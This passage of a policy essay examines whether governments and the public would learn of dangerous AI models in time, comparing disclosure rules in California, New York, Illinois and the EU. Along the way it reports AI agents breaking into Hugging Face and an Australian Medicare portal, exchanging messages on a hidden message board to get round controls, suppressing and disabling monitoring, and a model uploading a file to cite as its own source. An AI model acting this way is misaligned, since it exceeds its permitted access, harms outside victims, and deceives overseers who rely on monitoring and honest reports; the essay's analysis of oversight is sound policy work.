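Customers are a better safeguard as long as the company needs their money. They complain when a service slows down, and they compare the company's models with competitors'. A company whose public models stopped improving would lose business unless its rivals' models had also stopped improving. Some training methods may also depend on millions of customer interactions, which a secret project would not have. Staff turnover helps too, because people who leave for a rival know roughly what their old employer could do.

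A secret matters for less time when rivals are close behind, and Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a lead of a few months can come to represent much more progress. Suppose a company is three months ahead, or about 4 points on the index, when it automates its research and starts progressing four times as fast. Its rival reaches the same stage three months later and speeds up by the same amount. The lead is still three months, but it has grown to 15 points, a full year of progress at the old pace.

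A rival that independently automated its research would probably realise what the leader had been doing, but the public would learn nothing if both companies kept quiet. Because few companies are capable of this work, secrets are harder to keep from competitors and governments have fewer places to inspect. It also means everyone else would be left uninformed if just two or three companies decided not to publish.

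### Would anyone act on a warning?

Even a clear and early warning helps only if people respond to it. Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) opens with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley had students complete questionnaires while smoke slowly filled the room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reported it only 10% of the time.

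Yudkowsky argued that people look to others to learn whether an emergency is real, while everybody else is doing the same. A fire alarm solves this problem because it makes leaving socially acceptable. He argued that AI has no equivalent, so people will keep waiting for a sign that everyone recognises. They can't rely on experts to provide one either. In 1939, three years before he ran the first reactor, the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible.

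*Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a small disaster might not help either. An AI that is a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. A superintelligence would give no warning, so any disaster people survived would come from a weaker system, and they could easily draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, companies might argue that they had to build better AI quickly for defence.

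Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that society learns well from shocks. After COVID-19, governments did not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, although experts could not rule out a laboratory accident as the cause of the pandemic. NASA did learn from the fire that killed the Apollo 1 crew, because its engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to find the probable causes. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers, by contrast, mostly retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare.

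The break-ins of 2026 are a partial test. In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares described humanity's response to earlier signs as "a collective shrug", partly because AI models had tried to escape only in artificial tests. When agents then broke into real companies, the response was considerably stronger. Companies paused some of their training, Australia's parliament held hearings, and OpenAI found training rewards that had encouraged the behaviour. This was closer to NASA's response to the Apollo fire than Yudkowsky and Soares expected. However, engineers had traced the fire to probable faults in the cabin, while nobody could trace the agents' behaviour to a particular fault inside the model.

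But the pauses were short and voluntary, and the US government did not support a slowdown. The break-ins were also unusually good warnings because they had an identifiable victim and left a record of what the agents did. An intelligence explosion inside one company might produce only better test scores and some worried employees, which would be much easier to dismiss.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the September 11 attacks to argue that a shock tends to advance whatever plan is already at hand. The United States responded partly by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to do so and were ready when the opportunity came. A government could make use of even a few weeks' warning if it had already decided which evidence would justify an inspection or a halt. Otherwise, it would probably spend those weeks arguing about what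 the evidence meant.

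## What the law makes developers disclose, and when

A government with a plan for responding to a dangerous model must still find out that the model exists. As of December 2026, no American AI law requires a developer to tell the public about a model it uses only internally. Developers must send some confidential reports to California, and from 1 January 2027 they must send them to New York too. The European Union (EU) can learn about a model earlier, because one of its rules applies while the model is still in training.

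### California's SB 53

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or *SB 53*, on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" and have extra duties. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will affect AI policy elsewhere in the US and abroad.

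California's AI safety law requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* lists its contents, including security for the weights of unreleased models and plans for responding to incidents. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May, about two days after one of its teams noticed agents using the secret message board. The framework covers loss of control in general terms, and the law did not require OpenAI to add what its team had just seen.

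Actual events come under a separate duty to report "critical safety incidents". The law recognises four kinds:

- Someone steals, alters or gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

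A catastrophic risk means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. These thresholds are high enough that if a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident.

The developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent danger to life, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public does not see these reports, but the office will publish anonymised yearly summaries from 2027.

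Large developers must also send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summary is due every three months, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, but the law lets a developer propose another reasonable schedule. The newsletter also notes that the law bars developers from lying about these risks or how they manage them.

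### New York, Illinois and Europe

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that the act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, so a Californian company cannot avoid it by keeping its offices outside New York. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendment brought the act closer to California's law and changed the definition of large developers to one based on revenue instead of computing power. But New York will give developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

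Illinois has passed SB 315, the first American law to require third-party safety audits, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. They could reveal that a company's monitoring is poor, but they would be little help in learning about a break-in the week it happens.

The EU's AI Act uses a lower threshold of 10^25 operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching it, or of learning that a model will reach it. Companies reserve their chips well in advance, so they usually know before training starts that a model will reach the threshold. Developers must also report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused. Both legal duties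 have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until August 2026.

| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, incidents | Developers above 10^26 operations | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or a public safety authority in the 24-hour cases | Only anonymised summaries |
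| California, internal use | Large developers | The regular reporting date | Every three months, or another agreed schedule | Office of Emergency Services | No |
| California, new models | Developers above 10^26 operations | Release of a new or substantially changed model | By release | The public | Yes |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Not automatically |
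| EU, training | Developers of general-purpose models | 10^25 operations reached or expected | Two weeks | European Commission | The Commission publishes a list of models |
| EU code, incidents | Signatories | A serious incident | Five days for a serious cyber breach | The EU's AI Office | Not automatically |

### A break-in during testing

The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the condition about deceiving the developer could apply. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, calls this a mistake.

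The deception condition arguably applied. OpenAI's agents had got round its controls and were exchanging messages it had meant to prevent, in a test designed to measure hacking rather than disobedience. But a prosecutor would have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI and that the deception materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

A later case fits the wording better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents its staff used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Because reports to California are confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed one.

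The European code lists cyberattacks among serious incidents, but OpenAI would have had a reasonable argument that most of this incident fell outside the rules. Although one of the two models in the attack was already on sale, the internal research model did most of the hacking, and the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market.

The table shows what the due dates would have been if all three incident rules had applied in July. It counts from both 27 June, when OpenAI's responders identified the message board, and 20 July, when OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

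| Rule | Due, counting from 27 June | Due, counting from 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 72 hours | 30 June | 23 July |
| EU code, 5 days | 2 July | 25 July |
| California, 15 days | 12 July | 4 August |

OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, so none of the deadlines counted from 20 July would have brought the news forward. If counted from 27 June, New York's deadline would have fallen 11 days before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, and California's would have fallen during the attack. Counting from 27 June instead of 20 July makes a deadline 23 days earlier, compared with 12 days for shortening it from 15 days to three.

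However, the June alert probably would not have triggered any disclosure deadline, because the responders thought the test could safely continue. A useful rule would have to apply when an agent leaves the environment it was given, even if nobody has yet seen any harm.

None of these incident rules requires the developer to warn the victim. OpenAI had documented the break-in at the Australian Medicare portal by 12 August. If New York's rule had been in force and had covered the case, OpenAI would have had to report it to New York by 15 August, but Australia could still have waited until 10 September for OpenAI's email. New York's reporting system will also be open to the public, according to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, so victims will be able to report incidents themselves. But Hugging Face could not have named OpenAI when it announced the attack, and the Australian agency did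 not know it had been hacked.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under older laws against public nuisance and unfair competition, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonta called the hack one of 80 known incidents and said OpenAI's lack of transparency hides the full extent of the problem. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a challenge every major laboratory has found. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents, including some that METR's inquiry did not cover, but only long after the event.

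### A model used only inside the company for two months

Suppose a developer spends 90 days training a model with 5 × 10^26 operations, at a steady pace. Its staff start using the model on day 0, as soon as training ends, and the company releases it on day 60. There is no incident, but the model is much better at AI research than anything on sale.

The training run passes the European threshold after 2% of its computation, or about 1.8 days. The notice is due about 16 days into training, on day −74, and probably sooner because the company knew how large the run would be. The Commission would learn 134 days before release that the model was large. It would not learn what the model could do, because the company would not yet know either.

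California's first chance to learn about a model is the developer's quarterly summary of internal risks. If the reporting date falls at random, it has about a two in three chance (60/91) of landing in the 60 days before release. Otherwise the summary arrives after release. The summary covers only assessments the company has made, so it may contain little about a model that the company has not yet tested for catastrophic risks.

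The incident rules in California and New York would not require any disclosure here, because nothing has gone wrong. The public would get California's required report on the model by day 60, the day customers got the model. They would learn about it earlier only if the company disclosed it or someone leaked it, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview.

The company would never have to issue the public report if it never released the model, an option that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly discussed for future models. It could also argue that Europe's rules did not apply to a model it never meant to sell there. The confidential summary to California would then be the only routine notice.

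### What employees may reveal

Employees could fill some of these gaps by reporting what they know. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists stronger whistleblower protection among the law's main provisions. A developer may not punish a protected employee for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or an appropriate manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

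SB 53 protects whistleblowers only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. This might include an engineer who investigates alerts, but probably not a mathematician who notices that an unreleased model has become alarmingly good. Other California law protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking, but that is little help if the employee is worried about something legal, such as the company using a very powerful model internally without telling anyone. In Europe, general whistleblower protection has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

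The protection in SB 53 also depends on whom the employee tells. It doesn't cover disclosures to journalists, so the people who told Axios about unreleased models took a risk. It doesn't cover disclosures to outside evaluators either. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. Mowshowitz takes no position on whether the firings were justified but thinks they may discourage others from talking to evaluators. That seems likely, and evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look.

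### What the companies have promised

On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, none of which requires a company to tell the public about a new model. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying it agreed under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls.

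Sam Altman had already promised more than that when he matched Anthropic's pledge to give embedded outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. METR's team at Anthropic started in October. OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors, from 16 November, come with protocols for settling disputes, declaring conflicts of interest and delaying publication, listed in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

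The work is useful but narrow. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, examining whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, but its first assessment covers misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a scope that OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote is smaller. Transluce has six weeks to study the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and it may not share results about internal-only models with the public. That restriction removes much of the study's value as an early warning, even if the study helps OpenAI's safety work.

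In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

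This is well short of what Altman promised, because an ordinary employee does not need permission to speak to a colleague. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An evaluator with that job might have asked in June why a test was still running after the agents had left their assigned task.

OpenAI's promises to publish incidents go further than the law. The framework it announced on 16 September covers incidents that hurt no one, and it applies to training and testing as well as released products, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026). OpenAI published six cases that day, and the public learned of one about 11 months after it happened. In that case, from October 2025, a model uploaded a file to the internet and then tried to cite it as a source, according to The Indian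 Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

OpenAI's targets of six and 12 business days apply only to incidents that need little or no investigation. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes a slow track with no fixed timetable for complex cases, such as those where OpenAI may need to notify a third party. The break-in at the Medicare portal would almost certainly have gone on the slow track because the server belonged to a foreign government, so the incidents that outsiders most need to know about have no deadline. If the 12-day target had applied, the public would have heard about the break-in by 28 August, 27 days earlier than it did.

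On 18 November, OpenAI committed to investigating any failure of its safeguards, whether or not it did harm, and disclosing it where possible and appropriate. Any employee may propose an incident for publication, and the company's Safety Advisory Group decides if people disagree, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI also says it will search for incidents itself. The commitments set a limit of 35 seconds from the order for stopping a research model, but leave the timing of disclosure to OpenAI.

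### Should outsiders hear earlier?

Supporters of stronger rules want developers to report dangerous models and incidents while a model is still inside the company. Wiener and the legislators behind the New York and Illinois laws expect AI to advance faster than governments can act, so they have also asked developers to negotiate a joint safety framework that third parties would verify.

The industry has not been consistent about SB 53. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that California weakened the bill after technology companies lobbied against it. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose its confidential information. (Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California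 to strengthen its AI safety laws* says OpenAI had opposed the bill in 2024, but legislators introduced SB 53 in January 2025, so this must refer to an earlier bill, SB 1047.) Required monitoring would be a real improvement, since most of the delay in the 2026 cases came from companies not noticing what their agents had done, but it would help outsiders only if companies also had to report what they found.

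Opponents of earlier notice say it would give away trade secrets, and Charnock and colleagues pointed out that even knowing a new training run exists can help a competitor. This is a decent argument against immediate publication, but a confidential notice to a regulator, which the EU already requires, reveals much less to competitors. OpenAI also publicly disclosed the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof 11 days after training began, so keeping a training run secret cannot always matter that much.

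The security objection is stronger for incidents. If OpenAI had published everything it knew on 5 July, it would have described a flaw in JFrog's software before JFrog could fix it, and other attackers could have used the flaw against JFrog's customers. A regulator that collected such reports would also become an attractive target for spies. Both problems justify limiting what goes into an early report and who can read it, but they don't justify keeping the victim uninformed.

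The burden of reporting depends mostly on which incidents the law covers. If a company had 10,000 episodes of misbehaviour in a year and spent two hours reporting each, it would need about ten full-time employees. A company that size could afford them, but the state office would have to find the few serious cases among 10,000 reports. A rule limited to agents that enter an outsider's systems without permission would produce far fewer reports. By early October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about security incidents involving its agents, and a regulator could manage to read that many reports.

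Differences between the laws add to the burden, since a developer might have to report the same incident within three days in one place, five in another and 15 in a third. The Trump administration would prefer a single federal law to separate state ones. Such a law could lead to more notice if Congress copied the stricter deadlines, or less if it cancelled them.

Congress does not seem to have passed such a law by early December. Since October, the only visible activity has been company proposals. In October, OpenAI called for harmonised transparency rules and stronger public institutions to test models before release. At the end of November, Amodei proposed legislation on the pace of development, including his compulsory wait before developers use a new frontier model to build better ones. A regulator enforcing the wait would need to know when each company finished training a model, and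 no American law now requires companies to report that.

Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to cross an agreed capability limit. This could give outsiders notice before a jump in capability. But according to InfoCom, the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would play. It is therefore unclear who would see the evidence or whether they could stop a company that failed to provide it.
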